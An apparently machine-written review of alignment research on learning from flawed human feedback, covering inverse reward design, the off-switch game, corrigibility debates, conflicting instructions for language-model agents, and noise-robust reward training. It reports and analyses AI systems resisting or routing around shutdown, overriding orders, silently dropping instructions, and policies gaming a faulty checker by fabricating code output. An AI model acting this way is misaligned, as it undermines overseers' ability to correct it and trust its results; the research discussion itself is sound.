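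The choice of voters can matter more than the voting rule. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared four voting rules on juries representing the values of different centuries. When a jury's members all came from one century, the four rules produced the same answer in seven of nine cases, but juries from different centuries usually chose different answers. The rule seemed to matter more when a jury mixed jurors from several centuries.

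### Representative sampling of raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose raters by sortition, the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education. They trained one model on the panel's comparisons, another on everyone's, and a third on everyone's with each rater weighted by their chance of being on such a panel. A language model then ranked the three models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write.

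Against the model trained on everyone, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted model won only 52.0%. The weights reproduce the make-up of an average panel, so 52.0% is probably a better measure of what representation adds. The panel's model made about 20 passes through its small dataset, while the others made two. It still ranked first after shorter training, but the result depends on a single draw of the lottery. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the US part of the dataset.

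Representative sampling works best when the problem is a skewed pool of raters, as with the admissions chatbot's mostly well-off customers. The main objection is that demographic quotas are only a proxy for values, as Sana and colleagues acknowledge. Two people of the same age, religion and education can want opposite things. Fair sampling also doesn't protect a minority from being outvoted. If low-income students make up 20% of the chatbot's customers but 40% of all students, a representative panel would double their share of the votes, but the majority would still vote to remove the grant information.

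## Feedback that conflicts with the goal the agent has inferred

Suppose a household robot has learned from past instructions that its owner wants coffee delivered quickly. Today she tells it to take the longer of two routes. Three explanations fit:

| Explanation | In this example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The source erred | She thinks there is a spill on the short route, but it is clear | Keep the estimate and tell her |
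| The estimate is wrong | She cares less about speed than the robot had inferred | Revise the estimate |
| No candidate goal is right | She wants to avoid waking a baby, but the robot's possible goals don't include quiet | Follow the order without concluding anything about speed |

An agent that trusts its adviser less after every disagreement, as in the consensus check described earlier, in effect always assumes that the adviser is wrong, whereas an ordinary reward learner assumes that its own inferred goal is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the order alone can't settle which explanation is right.

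People do give feedback based on false beliefs about the situation. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial in which 211 participants helped plan a character's route past dangerous holes. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. These descriptions changed what people believed about the ground, and so changed the routes they preferred, their corrections and where they interrupted the character. A learner that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly could conclude that some people simply like long routes. Some participants may have taken the warning about slippery edges as advice on which route to choose, although the team tried to prevent this by wording it as a description.

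### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A reward that a designer writes down can also conflict with what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat a stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

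Here β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses this formula and Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are probable, given the reward it received.

For example, a designer tests a delivery robot on dirt and grass. The stated reward charges 1 point per cell of dirt and doesn't mention lava, so lava counts as 0. The robot then encounters a map with two routes to its target. The short route crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, and the long one crosses eight cells of dirt. Suppose lava could really be worth −20, 0 or +20 points:

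| True value of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −23 | −8 |
| 0 | −3 | −8 |
| +20 | +17 | −8 |
| Average | −3 | −8 |
| Worst case | −23 | −8 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally will drive through the lava. But all three possibilities lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the stated reward does not change how likely each one is.

Uncertainty alone doesn't stop the robot from taking the short route, because that route also has the better average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the probable rewards, which leads it to take the long route.

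The result would be different if the designer had tested the robot on this map and chosen among the three rewards in the table. With β = 1, a designer who valued lava at −20 would have written 0 only about 3 times in 10 million. The robot could then rule out a value of −20 and take the short route. What the robot should infer from a stated reward therefore depends on what the designer had considered.

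In simulations, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that optimized the stated reward as written. The method helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received 50 raw numbers for each cell. The task was harder when the stated reward depended on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could misclassify lava as a target.

One drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among its candidates, and its simple model of the designer's mistakes doesn't account for systematic mistakes. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several environments. The agent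 then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is unsure of its goal can also let a person check its plan. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when it has a reason to do so. In their game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has some value to the person, which the robot doesn't know for certain, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's aim is to benefit the person. Its incentive to wait is

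expected value of waiting − value of the better alternative (acting or switching off)

Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth 10 points and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 points on average. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and the incentive to wait is 4. If the robot were certain the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

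People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, and the robot thinks the action is harmful with probability q (less than half), then in this example

incentive to wait = 10 × (q − e)

The robot therefore waits only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. It defers to someone who errs 30% of the time if its own chance of being wrong is 40% (q = 0.4), but overrides someone who errs 10% of the time if that chance is 5% (q = 0.05). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the same trade-off appears. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

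Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on what the robot and the person each know. If the robot can learn about its goal in other ways, it may have a reason to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work showing that private information can lead even an agent with the right aims to resist shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a goal-inferring agent will shut down properly under four conditions, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed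 and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

### When overriding an order helps

An agent that receives many orders can learn what a person wants and then recognise their mistakes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measured the benefit as

autonomy advantage = expected reward of the robot's choice − expected reward of obeying

If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy provably never has a negative advantage, and its advantage is zero only if the person always gives the best order.

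Suppose a traveller asks a robot for the better of two trains 80% of the time, and the worse train scores 10 points lower. A robot that always obeys loses an average of 2 points per trip. A robot that has learned the traveller's preferences from many past orders overrides the mistaken 20% and loses none. It can learn these preferences because the traveller's mistakes are random rather than systematic.

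In the team's simulations, the robot gradually became less obedient, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Erratic people had more to gain from such a robot in the long run, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted because each order gave it less evidence of their preferences.

The advantage can disappear when the person cares about something that the robot's model leaves out. Suppose three trains take one, two and three hours, and only the two-hour train has the step-free access the traveller needs. The robot considers only goals about journey time. The one-hour train is best if the traveller likes short journeys, and the three-hour train is best if they like long ones. The two-hour train is never the single best choice, so the robot won't book it however often the traveller orders it to, whereas an obedient robot would book it every time.

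Milli and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. Robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still reached the full advantage. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

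They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the goal that best explains that order alone, then checks whether this goal would have led to the same choice. A single order has no other orders to contradict it, so almost every order should pass if the right goal is among the candidates. The orders for the two-hour train would fail. If too many orders fail, the robot continues to obey. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

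### Recognising that no candidate goal fits

A robot can comply with a correction and still learn the wrong goal from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body and unintentionally lowers it. If the robot's possible goals include distance from the table but not distance from people, it wrongly learns to carry objects closer to the table.

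Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way to detect this. The robot estimates both the person's goal and its confidence that the goal explains what they did. When someone demonstrates a movement,

probability of the movement ∝ exp(−confidence × cost of the movement under the goal)

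With high confidence, the robot expects people to choose movements with a low cost, while with zero confidence it treats all movements as equally likely. If a demonstration has a high cost under every goal, low confidence fits the demonstration best whichever goal the robot considers, so the probability of each goal barely changes.

Corrections during a task require a faster estimate. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

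confidence = k / (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much people dislike effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the person's push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest push has a squared size of 9, the person pushed almost straight towards the table, and the confidence is 3.5. If the smallest push has a squared size of 1, the confidence is about 0.39, because most of the person's effort went in another direction and they probably wanted something else.

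The team then collected pushes whose purpose it knew, and used them to convert confidence into a weight w between 0 and 1. This weight is roughly the probability that the correction concerns a feature the robot knows about. The robot updates the importance of each feature as follows:

new importance = old importance − step size × w × change in the feature

Suppose distance from the table has an importance of 0.5, the step size is 1 and a push reduces the distance by 0.4. An ordinary learner always uses w = 1, so it raises the importance to 0.9. With w = 0.1, the robot raises it only to 0.54.

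Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm's possible goals covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from the laptop, and ten of the demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When people instead demonstrated keeping the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot had no feature for, the robot had low confidence in every goal it could represent.

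In a separate study, another 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. For some corrections, the robot had the relevant feature, and for others it didn't:

| Does a known feature explain the correction? | Effect of estimating confidence on regret |
|---|---|
| Yes | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| No | Significantly lower regret (p = 0.001) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't feel that the robot completed the task better or understood them better. This is unsurprising, because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but can't teach it about a feature it lacks.

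The method can miss a gap in the robot's goals when a missing feature is correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some people's movements away from their bodies also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. The method can also raise false alarms. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, the robot's formula required them to lower it immediately, but most lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, although all 12 together pointed to the right goal. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose movements.

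A robot with more features can explain almost any single correction, so it needs more varied evidence to discover that something is missing from its model. Milli and colleagues advise including extra features, which makes a robot more obedient but may also make gaps in its model harder to detect.

When confidence is low, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction. Milli and colleagues would have it obey. These suggestions are easier to reconcile if the robot separates what it does now from what it learns from the correction. It could move away from the person as directed without concluding that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

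### Deference or interpretation

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues for deference because designers make mistakes that an agent may not suspect. In one of his games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 points in half of cases and −50 in the other half. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in the robot's code makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

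In 5% of games, the robot has the sign error and the risky action is disastrous. The robot takes that action whatever the person orders, even a shutdown. These games alone reduce the average result by 2.5 points, while the most the person can gain in any game is 2. The robot's uncertainty about its goal doesn't help, because the robot doesn't consider that the sign might be wrong.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. This earns 1 point when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But a hard-coded rule works only if the robot can't avoid it. In another version of the game, the faulty robot takes a route where the person can't give the shutdown order.

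Some researchers have tried to make deference more secure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can guarantee all five properties of a standard definition of corrigibility across a broad class of environments. These properties include accepting shutdown and not preventing it. As *The Oversight Game* describes it, the paper's alternative ranks several objectives in strict order and doesn't rely on uncertainty about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates.

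The argument for interpreting feedback is that blind obedience reproduces people's mistakes. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve people, and that building such an agent is an unsolved problem. A defender of interpretation can reply that tests such as those of Milli and Bobu will catch some faulty models. Carey answers that an agent that checks for some errors remains vulnerable to the rest. Milli and colleagues themselves conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

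Much of the disagreement goes away if designers treat orders to stop differently from other orders. Obeying a mistaken order to stop usually loses only the benefit of the action, while ignoring a justified one can do far more harm. There are exceptions, such as a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly is dangerous. Carey wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the agent's whole model of what people want. An agent with this safeguard could still work out what someone meant when they asked for the wrong train.

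### Language models and conflicting instructions

Language-model agents face the same problem with written instructions. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) studies agents that operate apps and distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first, the instruction contradicts itself, such as one to click a circular button "that is shaped like a square". In the second, the instruction is coherent but conflicts with the screen, such as one to click a red icon when the icon is blue. The screen is then evidence that the user made a mistake, but it doesn't show which icon they meant.

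Models can often recognise a conflict without mentioning it to the user. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller. The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked directly whether the roles were compatible, but didn't mention it in 50% of answers when given an ordinary task. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of answers, and refused in only 2%. About a third of the 30% that looked like compromises still favoured one side.

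The direct question prompted the models to look for a conflict, so the 96% measures their ability to recognise one, not how often they should have mentioned it. But a user who gets a one-sided answer without a warning has no chance to say which role matters more. *ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models, especially proprietary ones, are good at detecting conflicting requirements, so failure to notice probably isn't the main obstacle.

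When instructions conflict, which one an agent follows can depend on where they appear. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions for agents. When the two instructions were in the same message, agents followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, agents followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. Favouring a later message can make sense, since the user may have changed their mind, but order within a single message is much weaker evidence of what they want.

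Asking the user would often resolve the conflict, but agents don't always ask when it is most important. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on vague instructions for managing software systems. They asked more often when the instruction left out the target, such as which failed workspace to repair, but not when the purpose was vaguer or a mistake could do more damage. The paper's explanation is that it is easier to see what to ask when the target is missing than when the purpose is vague. How often a model asks also depends on the software around it. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in another coding tool, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit way to ask the user.

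Training can improve these decisions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to ask for clarification and did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so a combined test also counts questions about complete instructions as errors. On that test, CLEAT made the right decision 83.95% of the time, the best result among the methods compared. The test covers missing details rather than contradictions, so it doesn't show whether the agent would ask which of two conflicting instructions to follow.

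## Training on feedback that contains errors

A team that knows something about the errors in its feedback can account for them in training. For instance, it can use a known error rate to correct the rewards, or train the policy to withstand the worst errors the team considers plausible. Every such method needs information that the feedback alone doesn't provide.

### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

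Suppose a checker gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with a false positive rate of a and a false negative rate of b. A wrong output therefore earns a on average, and a right one earns 1 − b. The following formula moves these averages back to 0 and 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a pass counts as 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and a fail as −0.1 / 0.6 = −0.167. A right output passes 70% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, so their average corrected rewards are

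right output: 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.167) = 1

wrong output: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.167) = 0

The correction leaves individual rewards wrong and makes them more extreme. If a and b are both 0.45, a pass counts as 5.5 and a fail as −4.5, so it takes many more outputs for the average rewards to approach their correct values.

### Uniform errors

Errors are uniform if every wrong output has the same chance of passing and every right output has the same chance of failing. In that case,

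average observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × share of right outputs

Let a be the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer, and b the probability that it fails a right one. As long as a + b is below 1, a more accurate policy gets more reward on average, so the best policy is the same as with a perfect checker. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a policy that is right 80% of the time passes 58% of the time, and one that is right 10% of the time passes 16% of the time. The errors shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 42, which slows learning. If a + b equals 1, all policies get the same average reward and nothing can be learned. If it is above 1, less accurate policies get more reward.

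Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much learning slows under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training with checkers. GRPO generates several answers to the same question and gives each one a score:

score = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

It then makes answers with positive scores more likely. If p is the policy's share of wrong answers, the team's simplified model gives

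speed at which p falls = learning rate × (1 − a − b) × p² × (1 − p)² / spread of rewards

The sign of 1 − a − b determines whether the policy improves, and its size affects only the speed. False negatives particularly slow the final stage. Cutting an already small share of wrong answers to a tenth of its size multiplies the total training required by about three without false negatives, and by ten with them.

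Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the checks on Python tasks. A small Qwen model trained with these checks improved when a + b was below 1 and got worse when it was above 1. Even when the model improved, it didn't catch up with training without errors in the two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that with a + b = 0.7, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

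Other experiments in their review had mixed results. One Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that drop may have come from leaving out a standard limit on the size of each update.

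The Qwen results may also overstate how well training tolerates errors. A related Qwen model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have already seen the test problems. A good score after training on noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from them.

### When the correction makes a difference

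Applying the corrected reward before GRPO computes its scores has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the correction. If three of eight answers pass, for example, rewards of 1 and 0 give each pass a score of 1.29 and each fail a score of −0.77. The corrected rewards of 1.5 and −0.167 give the same scores.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) therefore applies the correction afterwards. In a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards, the corrected learning signal is, on average, exactly what error-free rewards would give. In standard GRPO the correction is approximate, because it must also estimate the spread of the true rewards.

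Correcting for uniform errors only makes the learning signal larger, much like raising the learning rate. The correction matters more when training balances the reward against something else, such as the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy. If errors shrink the reward but not the penalty, the policy stays closer to the original than it would with clean rewards.

The reported gains are moderate. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Noise-corrected GRPO* gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics, using reward models whose error rates the team had estimated from labelled examples. A different correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. It needs only the false negative rate, which a team can estimate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small language model. Sending every rejected answer to such a model and using its verdict instead of a formula gained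 about as much (2.6 to 2.8 points) and made each training step take 6% longer.

### Errors that depend on the output

Checkers often make errors on particular kinds of output, and this can change which policy scores highest. Suppose one policy solves problems and is right 80% of the time, while another writes Python code with an invented result and is right 10% of the time. A checker that accepts any answer containing the word "python", and is otherwise perfect, passes the first policy 80% of the time and the second 100% of the time. Correcting the rewards with a single false positive rate and a single false negative rate doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

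Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic because a perfect checker exists, so they could measure true accuracy throughout training. They then gave the checker one fault at a time:

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a certain format | Slower learning, until the policy stops using the format |
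| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker |

The two words had different effects because the policy learned a different style of answer with each. It added "Certainly" and mostly continued to reason correctly, but learning stalled because wrong answers passed too. With "python", it wrote code and made up its output.

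The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even if very few wrong answers passed at first, because the policy learned to produce more of the wrong answers that passed. By contrast, in an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, false positives from a real programming benchmark's incomplete tests raised the training reward but barely affected accuracy on new problems. They conclude that a policy's ability to find and reproduce an error matters more than how common the error is.

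Errors can also depend on the question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined claims that models learn well even when every stored answer is wrong, and found that some of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8% to 10% worse in mathematics than models trained on clean data. Real human errors in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. Improved training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO. Gupta and Joshi add that a correction failed even when it used the true error rates. The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so training on them rewarded errors it already tended to make.

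Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong outputs that a checker accepts. As with the mirror world, outside information is needed. Their method gets this information by auditing some of the policy's outputs to establish whether they are correct. If the resulting correction is strong enough to outweigh the checker's reward, it makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the outputs was enough to achieve both.

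### Flipped preference labels

A similar correction works for preference comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) looks at how far training has moved the policy from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. For outputs A and B, the log-ratio score is

h = ln(new probability of A / old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B / old probability of B)

If both outputs started at 10% and training moves A to 20% and B to 5%, then h = ln 2 − ln 0.5 = 1.39. DPO uses βh as the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, where β is a constant that the designers choose. If the label favours A, the loss is

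loss(A) = −ln(predicted probability that A is preferred)

and loss(B) is the equivalent for a label that favours B. Now suppose each label has a probability ε of being flipped. For a label that favours A, robust DPO uses

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × loss(A) − ε × loss(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 × loss(A) − 0.33 × loss(B). Its average over correct and flipped labels equals the loss that a correct label would give.

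Randomly flipping preference labels at a uniform rate below 50% doesn't change which output wins most comparisons. If people prefer output A to output B 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, A still wins 74% of comparisons. However, the reward gap between them shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, and correcting for the flips restores it.

The correction has a drawback when data are scarce. Because loss(B) − loss(A) = βh, the corrected loss can also be written as

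corrected loss = loss(A) − (ε / (1 − 2ε)) × βh

This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by widening the gap in favour of the labelled winner. Opposing labels limit the gap when a pair has many labels, but with only one, the policy can become extremely confident in a label that may be wrong. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by including the chance of a random answer in the predicted probability, which gives a loss that can't fall below zero.

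Robust methods can also fail when errors depend on what raters are comparing. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on preference-based tasks where a leading noise-robust method did significantly worse in some settings with such errors, and a method with no explicit protection often did better.

### Dropping labels that disagree with similar examples

Labels are more likely to be wrong on close calls than on obvious ones, so assuming the same error rate for every label is often unrealistic. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed SelectiveRM, which leaves out suspicious labels while training a reward model. The reward model judges single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

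The method uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest matching between two collections. One collection contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same answers with the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching an item from each is

cost = distance between the meanings of the two texts + disagreement between the label and the prediction

A label is easy to match if the model's predictions for similar answers agree with it. Standard optimal transport has to match every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a fixed share and trains on those matches. Suppose ten answers mean nearly the same thing, and nine are labelled "safe" and one "unsafe". If the model predicts "safe" for all ten and the share is 90%, SelectiveRM leaves out the "unsafe" label.

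SelectiveRM doesn't measure noise, so the designers have to choose what share of labels to keep. The best choice was close to the true share of correct labels. To estimate the noise in real datasets, the team used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. The last figure may be too high, because HH-RLHF records comparisons. A good answer can lose to a better one, and a method that scores answers one at a time would count that as an error.

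The team flipped labels in three datasets and measured how well each reward model predicted the original labels, using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best existing method reached 0.275 and 0.752, so it achieved most of the same gain.

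Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes correct labels agree with similar examples more than wrong labels do. It can therefore treat the minority's correct labels as noise when most raters share an error, as the Dawid-Skene algorithm can.

### Estimating error rates from a few clean labels

CleanRM, from October 2026, has the same lead author and uses a small set of trusted labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, had clean labels for 5% of the training data. The method works in two stages:

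1. A small network predicts a and b separately for each example. The method uses these rates to correct each noisy label with the formula (label − a) / (1 − a − b). It then uses optimal transport to compare the corrected examples with the clean ones, and adjusts the network to bring the two sets closer together.
2. The reward model trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For the label "good", this is ((1 − a) × loss for "good" − b × loss for "bad") / (1 − a − b), and the loss for the label "bad" has the same form with the roles reversed.

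If a and b are equal, this has the same form as the robust DPO loss. When the estimated rates are right, the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average. The table shows R² on clean test labels:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
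| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, which also uses clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a rate for each example accounts for much of the improvement. The reward models also produced safer policies. On HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, a Qwen model scored 0.794 after training with CleanRM, compared with 0.749 for TrainRef and 0.665 for ordinary training. However, several competing methods beat CleanRM on the average absolute error of the reward model's predictions.

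The test conditions were favourable. The team flipped labels at rates based on another model's predictions, so a network that reads the text had a good chance of learning the pattern. Real errors may depend on things the text doesn't show, such as a rater's fatigue. The main comparison also doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels, so it is unclear how much the noisy labels added. The "clean" labels were the original ratings. If the trusted raters in a real project shared a bias with everyone else, CleanRM could not detect it.

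### Training against the worst case

A team without clean labels could instead assume a limit on how wrong its feedback source is. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume that for any pair of outputs, the source's probability of preferring one over the other may differ from the ideal probability by up to ρ. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the most damaging errors within this limit. The policy generates the pairs during training, so it also influences which errors it encounters.

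The worst-case loss has a simple form, which takes two steps to derive. Let p be the source's probability of preferring A:

1. The expected loss on a pair is p × loss(A) + (1 − p) × loss(B). This changes in a straight line with p, so changing p by up to ρ adds at most ρ × |loss(A) − loss(B)|.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives loss(A) − loss(B) = −βh, so the most that errors can add is ρβ|h|.

Averaging over all pairs gives

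worst-case loss = ordinary loss + ρβ × average |h|

The penalty discourages the policy from changing the relative probabilities of two outputs. If the pairs are fixed and the policy can fit each one separately, then with ρ = 0.1 a 75% preference for A has the same effect as a 65% preference would without the penalty, and any preference between 40% and 60% has no effect. Worst-case training therefore narrows the gap between the two outputs in case the preference is wrong, whereas robust DPO widens it to undo the effect of random flips.

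The penalty doesn't always keep the policy near the reference when the policy generates the pairs. In a small example from the paper, the reference policy gives two answers equal probability. If the new policy gives one answer a probability of 88%, the average |h| is 0.42. Raising that probability to 99.3% moves the policy further from the reference but lowers the average to 0.07, because the policy then mostly generates pairs of identical answers, for which h is always 0.

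The paper's experiment used simulated preferences over 12 fixed answers per prompt and a policy with only seven adjustable numbers. The observed source favoured a style feature whenever it conflicted with the true reward, shifting preferences by up to 0.075. The team also tested an ordinary penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

| Training | Loss with ideal source | Loss with worst-case source | Average \|h\| |
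|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Worst-case | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Drift penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

Li and colleagues present this as a small sacrifice in exchange for robustness. But a policy that has learned nothing, and so still matches the reference, has a loss of ln 2, or 0.6931, whatever the source prefers. Worst-case training gave almost exactly this loss, so the errors probably did little harm because the policy learned almost nothing from the feedback. The drift penalty did almost as well, which fits Liu and colleagues' point that such penalties help stabilise learning when the reward model is noisy or wrong. A much smaller ρ, about 0.002, kept the true reward within 0.001 of that from ordinary training but gave much less protection.

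The right value of ρ is unknown in practice. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on validation results, disagreement between annotators, or the designers' tolerance for risk. But disagreement doesn't reveal the errors that annotators share, so a ρ based on it may be too small.

### What each method must know

| Method | What the team must know | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected reward or robust DPO | The error rates, and that errors are uniform | A wrong rate mostly changes the speed of learning, but errors that depend on the output can change the best policy |
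| SelectiveRM | Roughly how many labels are wrong, and that wrong labels stand out | It keeps wrong labels or discards correct ones |
| CleanRM | A few correct labels from similar examples | It misjudges the error rates and can learn the trusted raters' biases |
| Worst-case training | The largest likely error, ρ | If ρ is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the policy learns little |

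A wrong estimate of the error rates is often harmless when errors are uniform. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, but the team assumes both are 0.4. The average corrected rewards of right and wrong outputs then differ by 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 instead of 1, so the policy may take steps that are too large but in the right direction.

The greater danger is that the error rates change during training. One model judge described earlier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it also rejected 20% of right answers from both, a + b would rise from 0.52 to 1.03 as the policy improved. If the errors were uniform, training would begin to favour wrong answers, and a correction based on the original rates wouldn't prevent this. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

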